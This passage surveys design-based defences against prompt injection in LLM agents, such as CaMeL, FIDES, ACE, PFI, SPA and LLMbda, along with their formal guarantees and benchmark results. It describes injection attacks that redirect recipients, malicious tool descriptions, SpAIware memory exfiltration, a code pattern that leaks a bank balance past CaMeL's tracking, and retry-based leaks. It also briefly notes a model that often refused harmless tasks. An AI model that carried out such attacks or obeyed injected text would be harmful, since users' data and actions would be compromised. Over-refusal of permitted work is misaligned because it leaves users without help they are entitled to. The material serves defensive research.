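FIDES's planner picks each call after the previous one has returned, so it can inspect a hidden email halfway through a run and then follow an instruction inside it. CaMeL prevents this by having its planner write a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. Ordinary code then executes the program. An email that arrives during the run can change a variable's value, but it can't add a tool call to the program.

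In exchange, the planner must decide in advance what to do with data it will never see. If an email requires an action the program doesn't include, the agent can't take that action.

### How CaMeL runs a program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which keeps the two models of the Dual LLM pattern but fixes a weakness in it. Willison (2025) explains the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the model may extract the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then makes only the calls the user wanted but sends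 the document to the attacker.

To catch such errors, CaMeL tracks every value as well as protecting the sequence of calls. It has four parts:

- The planner writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results.
- The interpreter executes the program, calls the tools and stores the results. It labels each value with the sources it came from and the readers who may see it. CaMeL's name for these labels is capabilities.
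- The quarantined model extracts information from text. The program calls it like any other function and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
- The policies are Python functions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy on the call, its arguments and their labels, and the policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

When a line of the program computes a new value, the interpreter derives its labels from those of the values the line uses, as in ordinary taint tracking. The quarantined model's answer has to carry the labels of everything the model read, so each call to that model can still cause over-tainting.

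Willison also sees a privacy benefit. The company hosting the planner never receives the emails, so a user could send requests to a large commercial model and run a smaller quarantined model on their own computer.

### Ana's request as a program

For Ana's request to summarise her three newest emails and send the summary to Ben, the planner might write:

```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
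    "Summarise these emails",
    emails, output_schema=str)
send_message(to="Ben", message=summary)
```

The interpreter then labels the values as follows, assuming again that only Ana and Ben received all three emails.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `3`, `"Ben"` and the instruction to summarise | Ana's request | everyone |
| `emails` | the senders, through the mail tool | {Ana, Ben} |
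| `summary` | Ana's request and the senders | {Ana, Ben} |

Suppose the policy for `send_message` requires that the recipient's name came only from Ana's request and that the recipient is allowed to read the message. Ben meets both conditions, so the message goes out. As with FIDES, an injection in one of the emails could corrupt the summary but not change who receives it.

Now suppose Ana asks the agent to send the summary to whoever requested it. The program needs another line:

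```
recipient = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Who asked for a summary?",
    emails, output_schema=EmailStr)
```

The senders are now among the sources of `recipient`, so the policy denies the call, or the system asks Ana to approve the address. Garby and Gordon got the same result with a CaMeL-style agent written in their small programming language. The quarantined model extracted a recipient from an email, and the address kept its untrusted label when it was passed to the call.

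A legitimate request for a summary would also be blocked. The address depends on text a stranger could have written, so this isn't over-tainting. A policy could allow legitimate requests by accepting any address in Ana's contact list.

### Branches the planner has to foresee

Ana's earlier request to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting depends on what the emails contain. FIDES handled it by letting the planner inspect a yes-or-no answer, which made the planner's context untrusted. In CaMeL, the answer can go to an `if` statement instead:

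```
emails = read_emails(number=3)
meeting = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Does an email request a meeting? If so, when?",
    emails, output_schema=Meeting)
if meeting.requested:
    set_event(title="Meeting", time=meeting.time)
```

The planner never receives the answer, so nothing untrusted enters its context. An attacker who writes to Ana can decide whether `set_event` runs, which researchers call branch steering, and can choose the time. But they can't make the agent forward her emails, because no branch of the program does that.

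Branches cover only the cases the planner thought of. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) traced most of the CaMeL agent failures they examined to plans written before the data was available. In some tasks, the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent would have made another call, but the CaMeL program had no code for it.

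In other tasks, an agent requested data on a particular machine or period but received data on a similar one. The program had no step that compared the result with the request, so it continued with the wrong data.

The planner also needs to know the structure of each tool's results in advance. An ordinary agent can see from a list of emails that the sender's address is in a field called `from`, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that reads this field without first seeing the emails. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the returned data to every tool, as the original tests of CaMeL had done. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

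Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for, because the planner can't know which windows or buttons will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The planner still writes all the loops and branches at the start, but the program checks the screen as it runs. A quarantined model that can read images describes the current screenshot, and the program acts only if the description matches what the next step needs. An additional check compares what the screenshot shows with the underlying structure of the page and stops the run if it detects an attack.

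### When a program fails

Programs written without seeing the data often contain mistakes, such as reading a field that doesn't exist. An ordinary agent would read the error message and try again. This is risky for CaMeL because an error message can contain untrusted text. For example, when Python fails to convert text to a number, its error message quotes that text, which could contain an attacker's instruction.

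CaMeL therefore censors error messages before they reach the planner, as Garby and Gordon describe. After a failure, the planner writes a new program without receiving the attacker's words. The failure can still depend on the data, so repeated attempts can leak information and influence what the planner writes next.

Peters-Gill and colleagues avoided this by not retrying failed programs, so the planner has to include any error handling in the original program. In one task about a cooling machine's sensors, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that would send a simpler question if a reply began with an error marker. The program could respond to the error without the planner seeing the reply.

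Some mistakes are visible before the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a checking stage between planning and execution. Their tool turns the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every step the program could take and every order in which it could take them. It labels each variable by origin, in the order

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model,

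and gives a computed value the highest label among its inputs. A standard verification program called a model checker then tests rules such as

**AG**(send_direct_message → recipient is trusted),

where **AG** means "at every step of every possible run". Ana's original program satisfies this rule because "Ben" is written into it. The version that extracts a recipient from the emails violates it, and the checker can reject the program before the agent reads a single email.

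Rules of this kind can also cover the order of steps, which is hard to express in CaMeL's own policies because each check covers a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that a security team must approve any decision to disconnect a computer from the network. Under CaMeL alone, a program without the approval step could run a long analysis of an alert and fail only at the end. The model checker finds the missing step before the program runs and returns a path through the program that breaks the rule. The system translates this path into plain language, and the planner writes a corrected program. This feedback contains no untrusted data because no tool has run yet.

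The advance check can't determine who may read a particular email, so CaMeL still has to check readers while the program runs. The check also treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of repetitions, which keeps the map finite but may lead it to reject safe programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that advance analysis is hard partly because of Python features such as exceptions and variables without fixed types. It recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. Such a language would be easier to check, but CaMeL uses Python because models have been trained on much more of it.

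### Tasks whose instructions are in the data

A request to pay a bill names the action, so CaMeL's planner can write the call to `send_money` and leave the amount and account number to the data. A request to do everything on a to-do list doesn't name the actions. The planner can't write the calls because it hasn't read the list, and it has no part in the run after the program reads it. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure. The planner could plan for a few common tasks and have the quarantined model sort each item into one of them, but any other item would remain undone.

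PRUDENTIA, the planner built on FIDES, can prompt the user to endorse such a list. A plan-first system could offer the same choice by adding the approved text to the request and planning again.

The quarantined model can also lack information that the planner has. It receives only the text and the question in the program, so it may be unable to tell which of two meetings the user meant. If it could ask the planner for clarification, an attacker could use that request to pass an injection to the planner.

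### CaMeL on newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in CaMeL's original tests on AgentDojo, it prevented more attacks than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. In their own tests on newer models, they divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents and added an orchestrator, an agent that receives the user's request and assigns parts of it to the others. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL.

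They tested CaMeL without any policies, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance, not that of the checks on sources and readers. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their modified version of CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
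| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on the two most vulnerable models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

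The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. In one task, the user wanted to send two colleagues feedback on their websites, and one of the websites contained an injection. The orchestrator's program correctly stored the feedback in a variable, but then inserted the variable's contents into the written request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the injection and added a call that sent a malicious link.

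Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request to another agent into an instruction and data. The receiving planner reads the instruction, which must not depend on any tool result, and can refer to the data only by name. The data keeps its labels, so the receiving agent could also enforce policies on it.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of maintenance tasks for industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points, and Multi-CaMeL added less than one point to that loss on average. The pattern was broadly similar on the modified AgentDojo, though Fable 5's scores there are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks.

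Stronger models therefore seem better at writing programs for data they can't see, just as they were better at using FIDES's variables. But a loss of 13 points without any policies is substantial, and adding policies can only block more calls.

### How other systems separate planning from data

Several other systems protect the planner from untrusted data but differ in when they fix the plan and what they let the planner see. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, which plans one step at a time and returns only trusted results to the planner. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) proposes Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), which works similarly but can return untrusted text if the user approves. ACE (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole plan first,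 as CaMeL does, and is designed for agents whose tools may themselves be malicious.

| System | When it fixes the plan | What returns to the planner | How it checks data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | before any tool runs | censored error messages | by sources and readers, at each tool call |
| ACE | before any tool runs | no tool results | by the clearance of each app, before the run |
| f-secure | one step at a time | trusted results | by integrity, before data reaches the planner |
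| PFI | one step at a time | trusted results, and untrusted text that the user approves | by integrity, with an alert before a privileged action |

The step-by-step systems can adapt to trusted data. In this respect they are closer to FIDES than to CaMeL and ACE, which can adapt only if the program already contains the right branch. CaMeL and ACE keep even trusted results away from the planner, so an untrusted result mislabeled as trusted can't hijack it.

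### f-secure's planner and executor

In f-secure, the planner writes one step in a fixed format, with fields for the tool, its inputs and the expected output. An executor, which is ordinary code, runs the step. A security monitor stores the output under a reference such as `{Data_output:1}` and checks its label before the planner can read it. The planner then writes the next step.

The monitor checks each item in a result separately. In one example, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The mailbox contains two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The monitor passes only the colleagues' emails to the planner, which can then send the notification because $1,024 is over the limit.

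This works only if the sender reliably indicates who wrote the text. A colleague who forwards an outsider's email could pass an injection directly to the planner. The same mistake in CaMeL would mislabel a variable, but the planner still wouldn't read the text.

Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data can't influence which steps the planner writes. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two sets of data that contain the same trusted items but may have different untrusted ones. For every request q and every sequence of steps π,

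Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

This is noninterference for the plan but not for the values behind the references, so an attacker could still replace Bob's address in the meeting notes. When a step fails, f-secure requests a new one from the planner. If untrusted data can cause the failure, it can therefore influence the sequence of steps. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that aim to make a component fail.

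f-secure was tested on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a user's tool returns an injection meant to trigger one of the attacker's tools. Utility was measured on a different benchmark without attackers. In the table's relational tasks, the agent answers questions from a small database. Each column compares an ordinary agent with f-secure.

| Model | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | Relational tasks completed |
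|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% → 0% | 71.4% → 71.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.7% → 0% | 90.5% → 95.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.9% → 0% | 61.9% → 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.4% → 0% | 100% → 95.2% |

Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result in InjecAgent as untrusted, so the planner never received an injection. The attack success rates of zero confirm that the monitor withheld these results as intended. The utility figures are encouraging but come from simple tasks, and all four models are now several generations old.

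### PFI's two agents

PFI has a trusted agent, which holds the user's permissions and plans the task, and an untrusted agent, which reads untrusted data. As in FIDES, the trusted agent receives only names, such as `#DATA0`, in place of untrusted results and the answers to its questions about them.

PFI's untrusted agent, unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, can have its own tools, such as web search or access to a public folder. PFI restricts the agent with access tokens, the credentials that services like Google Drive already use to limit what a program may do. An injection could make the agent search for the wrong thing, but its token wouldn't let it read Ana's private files.

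PFI alerts the user in two situations:

- Untrusted data is about to enter a tool call that the untrusted agent couldn't make itself, or the agent's final answer.
- The trusted agent wants to read untrusted text and follow it. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context as if the user had written it.

The second kind of alert lets PFI handle Ana's to-do list, but the first kind makes PFI stricter than FIDES or CaMeL on ordinary tasks. Under PFI's default settings, Ana would get an alert before the agent sent Ben the summary, and another if it quoted the summary in its reply to her. She could stop the alerts by permanently trusting her mailbox, but then any stranger's email would reach the trusted agent.

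Kim, Choi and Lee tested PFI on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and 19 shell tasks from the AgentBench benchmark. They added attacks that supply false data or phishing links instead of instructions, and changed some travel tasks to rely on user reviews, which attackers can easily manipulate. Their main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes and on which every attack fails.

With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 81.4% of the AgentDojo tasks, but only 12.4% were completed safely. PFI raised the share of tasks completed safely to 61.9% on AgentDojo, and from 0% to 68.4% on the shell tasks. Kim, Choi and Lee also made a version of f-secure by switching off parts of PFI. On the same measure, it scored 40.2% on AgentDojo and 10.5% on the shell tasks. It scored lower than PFI because it couldn't act on instructions in untrusted data and had no defence against false data.

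Kim, Choi and Lee tested PFI with four models, and no attack succeeded against it. However, they counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI showed an alert, because the user might refuse. PFI produced 144 alerts on AgentDojo, about 1.5 per task, compared with 399 for an agent that asks before every tool call. The researchers report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged action, even if the data is harmless, so Ana's alert about her accurate summary would count as correct.

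The models also made mistakes with the hidden data. Of 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and PFI didn't, 54.6% failed because the model used a data name incorrectly and 21.3% because it asked the untrusted agent a poor question. The models were from 2024, so newer ones might do better, as they did with FIDES and CaMeL.

### ACE's abstract and concrete plans

CaMeL's planner treats the tool descriptions as trusted input. That is reasonable if the user's company wrote the tools, but not if anyone can publish an app for the agent to use. Li and colleagues show how a malicious app can exploit the same trust in IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation. In one example, a user wants to compare fares from two taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner follows it, so the user sees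 only QuickRide's price.

ACE prevents this by planning before it looks at the installed apps:

1. An abstract planner reads only the user's request. It invents the apps it would like to have, with a name, a description and the types of their inputs and outputs, and writes a program that uses them.
2. A concrete planner matches each invented app to an installed one. It considers each pair separately, so QuickRide's description can't affect whether MetroHail is chosen.
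3. Ordinary code checks that no data flows to an app without the necessary clearance. If the program passes this check, ACE runs each app in its own isolated environment.

For Ana's request, the abstract plan might use `EmailReader`, `TextSummarizer` and `MessageSender`. The user assigns clearances to apps, so ACE can check whether the messaging app may receive the text of Ana's emails. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't check whether Ben may read them. In an example from the paper, a program loads a user's bank details and emails them. ACE rejects the program before it runs because the email app has clearance for personal data but not for financial data.

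ACE also checks the type of each result. When QuickRide returned an instruction to report a false price for its competitor, the program raised a type error because it required a number. The user still received MetroHail's correct fare. If the program had required text, the instruction would have passed the type check, but it would still have been data in a fixed program.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues (2025) also had ACE rank possible plans by the permissions they need. A plan whose apps need only file access ranks above one whose apps need both file and network access. If neither plan's permissions contain the other's, ACE ranks neither plan higher.

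With ACE, no attacker app ran in any of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. ACE used the right app in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and in about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5 72B. These percentages measure only whether the right app ran without an error, because InjecAgent's apps return fixed text and the benchmark doesn't check the final answer. On more demanding tasks, of the kind Wu and colleagues used for f-secure, ACE with GPT-4.1 produced the correct final result in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of task.

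In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's app three times. The concrete planner selected the app because its description suited the user's request, such as analysing market data for an investment, and not because of an injection. Li and colleagues don't count these cases as security failures because the app was appropriate for the task. But the planner would select a malicious app with an accurate description in the same way, and that app would receive whatever data its clearance allows.

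## What the guarantees cover

In FIDES, CaMeL and ACE, "deterministic" describes only the label check, which always makes the same decision for the same labels, whatever text the model produces. The model's output still varies from run to run. If Ana makes the same request twice, FIDES's planner may pass her emails to the quarantined model the first time and inspect them the second time. The labels then differ, so a policy that requires a trusted call allows her message to Ben in one run and blocks it in the other.

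A deterministic check holds against every possible attack text, which cannot be established by testing on a benchmark. But its value depends on assumptions about the rest of the system and on which property the designers proved. Some of these properties still leave an attacker considerable influence.

### Four assumptions

The guarantees assume that the source labels are correct, that every action passes through the check, that the policy is sound and that the tools are trustworthy. If one of these is false, the check can work exactly as designed and still let an attack through:

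- Source labels: *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. If the developer labels it trusted, an attacker can send an invitation containing instructions, and the agent can act on them with a trusted label.
- Complete checking: in an attack called SpAIware, an instruction stored in ChatGPT's memory made it show an image with each answer. The image's web address contained the user's messages, so loading the image sent them to the attacker. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, so a developer whose app loads images has to extend the check to replies.
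- Policy: suppose Ana has to approve every message, but her approval covers the next use of the tool instead of the exact text. An injected call can use the approval she gave for her own reply to send out private data. The policy then blocks her reply because the approval is gone.
- Tools: a malicious tool provider can hide an instruction in a tool's description, for example to pass the user's secret login key to that tool. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so the resulting call would look trusted too.

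For a guarantee to apply, the system that runs also has to match the one in the proof. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strict configuration of its checker cuts off certain paths from untrusted data to harmful actions. All of the paper's experiments use a different configuration, which can allow some calls that the path check proposed to block.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues show that their tracker can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. This property concerns the datastore, which contains everything the tools can read or change, such as files and messages. Each item is either public or secret, and an attacker sees only the public ones. Two datastores d₁ and d₂ are low-equivalent, written d₁ =ʟ d₂, if their public items are the same.

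Suppose the agent starts with the datastore d₁. Let g be the function that describes what its sequence of tool calls does to a datastore. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =ʟ d₂,

and that this holds for every starting datastore and every part of a run. In other words, the same calls on a datastore with different secrets must produce the same public items. If one call copies a salary file to a public web page, the two pages differ and the agent violates explicit secrecy.

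Taint tracking prevents this by checking each call. When a tool writes an item, the tracker joins the labels of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. If any of these labels is secret, the result is labelled secret, and the policy stops the tool from writing it to a public item. The public items the agent writes therefore depend only on public data, which is the same in d₁ and d₂. The public items still match after the first call, so the same argument applies to every later call.

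The formula keeps each call's arguments from the original run. If the model reads a salary and writes it into a public message, the repeated call sends the same number, so the formula doesn't detect the leak. The tracker is stricter and does detect it, because the argument inherits the context's secret label. The analysis also treats the model as a deterministic function, although real models usually sample their output randomly.

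Explicit secrecy permits implicit flows. Suppose Ana asks her agent to close a course's public sign-up form if a private budget file shows that the money has run out. The agent reads the file and calls `close_form()`, so anyone who sees the closed form can infer what the file says. The agent still satisfies explicit secrecy, because the same call would close the form even if the budget were different. The definition doesn't cover the fact that, with a different budget, the agent would have left the form open. Costa and colleagues' basic confidentiality policy doesn't block the call either, because it checks the labels of arguments and the call has none. A stricter policy could check the label of the call itself.

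Noninterference would rule out this leak, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. They say it would essentially forbid their agents from making any call that may change something public after a call that may have read a secret. After opening one private email, Ana's agent couldn't post anything in a public channel, even something unrelated to the email. Costa and colleagues note that TaintDroid, an earlier tracker for Android phones, made the same compromise. Their model also leaves out timing and network packet size, both of which can reveal information.

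### Noninterference when the model is random

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a property stronger than explicit secrecy for LLMbda, the small language for writing agents. They argue that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as in an agent that turns text into tool calls.

Their property compares the probabilities of what an observer sees. Suppose an agent outputs "yes" or "no" in public, and the probabilities depend on which of two secrets it started with:

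| Secret | "Yes" | "No" | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A run produces no output if it never finishes or if a failed label check stops it. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible outputs for secrets A and B. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference requires μ = ν, so this agent fails. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) requires only that there be a third set of numbers ω with

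μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σω ≤ 1,

where the first two comparisons apply to each output separately. The smallest possible ω here is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The sum is 0.9, so the agent passes. If secret A led to "yes" with probability 0.9 and secret B led to "no" with probability 0.9, ω would have to add up to at least 1.8, and the agent would fail.

When every run finishes, TIPNI is the same as ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the statistical distance between μ and ν (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities) is at most the average probability of no output. In the table, the distance is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. TIPNI therefore guarantees little for an agent whose runs often fail a label check.

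To prove that LLMbda satisfies TIPNI, Garby and colleagues define a second version of the language that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes secret. This version gives the same probabilities for both secrets because it never uses them. It also produces each visible output at least as often as the original, so its probabilities can serve as ω. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, which applies to every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run. The verified development also includes the interpreter that calls the model.

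LLMbda handles implicit flows with a program-counter label, which records the labels of the decisions that led to the current step. In Ana's example, the decision to close the form depends on the budget, so the call runs under a secret label and a check in the tool can stop it. This is less restrictive than the rule Costa and colleagues feared, because a program can examine the budget in a separate copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. The main conversation stays public, so the agent can still post about something else.

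### Two leaks in CaMeL, and a reply

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label tracking misses some implicit flows. CaMeL blocks a program that emails an attacker directly from a branch that depends on the user's bank balance. But this version gets past it:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich")
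```

If the balance is above the threshold, the first branch sets `tmp` to `False` and gives it a secret label. The second branch doesn't run, so `rich` stays `True` and keeps its public label. The last condition therefore looks public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, the second branch sets `rich` to `False` and no email goes out. The attacker can therefore tell from the email whether the balance is above the threshold. The tracker doesn't detect this leak because it updates labels only in branches that run.

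LLMbda avoids the problem in its conversation history by stopping a run when a step that depends on a secret would change a public conversation. The stop can reveal a bit of information about the secret, which TIPNI allows.

The other leak comes from CaMeL's retries. The loop that starts each new attempt runs outside CaMeL's label tracking. An attacker who can keep triggering retries could therefore extract a whole secret one bit at a time, by observing whether a policy blocked each attempt. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, instead tests its program in an artificial environment, where it can correct mistakes without learning anything from real data. It uses the real tools only once the program works.

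Peters-Gill and colleagues responded to both criticisms. They accept that multi-CaMeL inherits the first leak because it uses CaMeL's interpreter. They argue that the protocol is still sound because it assumes correct tracking, but this doesn't help anyone running the current code. Multi-CaMeL avoids the second leak because it doesn't retry failed programs. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which labels values according to the conditions that control them, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* leaves verifying that mode to future work.

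### Branch steering

Peters-Gill and colleagues aim for control-flow integrity, a weaker property than noninterference. An agent has this property if its tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may branch, and untrusted data may determine which branch runs.

Branch steering, as in Ana's calendar task, is compatible with control-flow integrity but violates TIPNI, because untrusted text changes what the agent does. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave a formal comparison to future work.

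The control an attacker gains from branch steering depends on the plan. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Before reading the file, the planner wrote a loop that could read an instruction and run the matching tool, with a case for each tool. The program was then fixed, so the attacker couldn't add to it, but it already contained every tool. The attack succeeded in two runs.

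Control-flow integrity can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if any tool in a hierarchy of two or more agents returns untrusted data, some user request violates control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it on its own. The proof assumes that agents can include earlier tool results in the instructions they pass on. Multi-CaMeL prevents them from doing this.

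### Labels on whole branches

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a system that writes a plan first, like CaMeL, but checks all its labels before it runs any tools. Like LLMbda, SPA uses a program-counter label. If pc is the label of the current step and λ(p) the label of a condition p, every step inside the branch is checked with the label

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p).

In Ana's calendar task, the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer to whether an email requests a meeting. That answer is untrusted, so every step in the branch counts as untrusted too. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan, even if Ana chose the title and time herself.

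SPA applies the new label to both branches because either one could run. Its planning language also makes the `rich` program impossible to write, because a plan can't assign a new value to an existing variable or use a variable after the branch that created it ends. If SPA rejects a plan, it neither returns a reason to the planner nor requests another plan, so there is no retry loop to exploit.

These rules also apply across separate requests. In one example, a user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. SPA stores the number with its untrusted label, so it is still untrusted on Tuesday.

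In Girrens and Wang's test on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against SPA with label checks, but it completed only 29.0% of the tasks, compared with 53.0% without the checks. On a version with several requests per session, the attack success rate with the checks was 0.2%, and utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks mostly rejected plans in which an important action used data from an untrusted source. Many of the labels marking data as untrusted were accurate, so better tracking wouldn't make those plans acceptable under the same policy.

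### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Some agents disclose private data because their users want them to. If Ana's assistant shares her free times with anyone who requests a meeting, it violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same checks, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

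A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same input, the secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. An agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent has a leak with the same two secrets. The attacker may give the reference agent a different input.

For example, suppose an email gets Ana's assistant to send her calendar to the sender. This isn't a new leak, because the sender could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. But if the email gets the assistant to send a password reset code too, the assistant fails, because the reference agent would never send one.

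The verdicts on these two cases, and on the plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer, show how the properties differ:

| Property | Sends the calendar | Sends the reset code | Sends 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Explicit secrecy | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Relative security | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Relative security can be too lenient, though. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker only whether a guess at a secret number is right, but an injection makes the real agent reveal the number. The real agent is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have distinguished any two numbers by guessing one of them to the reference agent. But the attacker learns in one message what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. A stricter version, uniform relative security, doesn't allow the guess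 to depend on the secret, so it rejects this agent.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that takes certain tools away from an agent when it first reads untrusted content. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The fence removes every tool that an injection can call, and no later input gives any of them back.
- Each injection causes only one tool call.
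- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing doesn't depend on secrets or on which calls the checker refuses.
- The attacker can't see refused calls.

The theorem covers runs that finish. For runs that may continue forever, the model must also not keep obeying injections without end.

In outline, the proof is that the model can follow an injected instruction only after reading it, and by then the fence has removed the tool, so the checker refuses the injected call and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during this step, and then both agents continue with the same plan. If the fence came later, the agent could read the email and then a secret, and an injected call could send out the secret before the fence took effect.

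This is essentially the rule that blocked Ana's first summary. The blocked message isn't a failure under relative security because the reference agent can't send it either, and even an agent that refuses every call is relatively secure.

The proof checker Isabelle/HOL has verified the theorem, along with results for 25 example agents. These proofs cover only agents with a fixed plan. FIDES's planner chooses each call after seeing earlier results, so there is no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The proofs also exclude systems with several agents, attacks that cause harm without revealing anything (such as deleting a file), and tools whose answers depend on the request (such as a search engine run by the attacker). They don't measure how likely a leak is.

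Limiting each injection to one call also excludes an important kind of attack, in which injected code changes data that the plan later uses. Suppose the plan sends an email's text back to its sender, and an injected program replaces the stored text with a secret. The plan's own call then sends the secret, using a tool the fence had to leave available. A related theorem covers longer injected programs, but only if they run in a sandbox that discards their changes and the checker blocks both their calls and their attempts to read more data.

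The fence theorem compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads. With other defences, this restriction can hide a leak. Suppose an injection requests a permitted web page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker could learn the secret from whether a request arrives, but the comparison excludes these two runs because their message counts differ. A second attacker model, which accounts for the timing of each step, includes such leaks.

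### False content that the policy allows

An injection can still corrupt the content that variables carry. For example, it might make Ana's summary falsely report that a meeting has been cancelled. The summary is correctly labelled untrusted, but Ana's policy allows untrusted text to reach Ben, so the summary correctly passes every check and Ben misses the meeting.

False content can do more damage when the agent acts on it, as with the attacker's account number in the SPA example. A policy that rejects untrusted account numbers prevents payment to the attacker, but it also stops the agent from paying genuine invoices.

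Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with 1,296 attacks across three models, and two succeeded. This shows how few attacks may be left once other defences work. Both successful attacks were repetitions of one case, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. The agent's program had endorsed the contents before reading them.

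In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a program for the user's task wouldn't include. Fixing the plan is generally enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 really test the labels.

Without endorsement, the labels blocked the attack that had succeeded with it, but Randori also completed fewer harmless tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36. Garby and colleagues see the payment case as a limit of information-flow defences in general, since an agent would have to judge whether the file's contents look suspicious. They prove that endorsing untrusted data can't make secret data public, which limits the damage.

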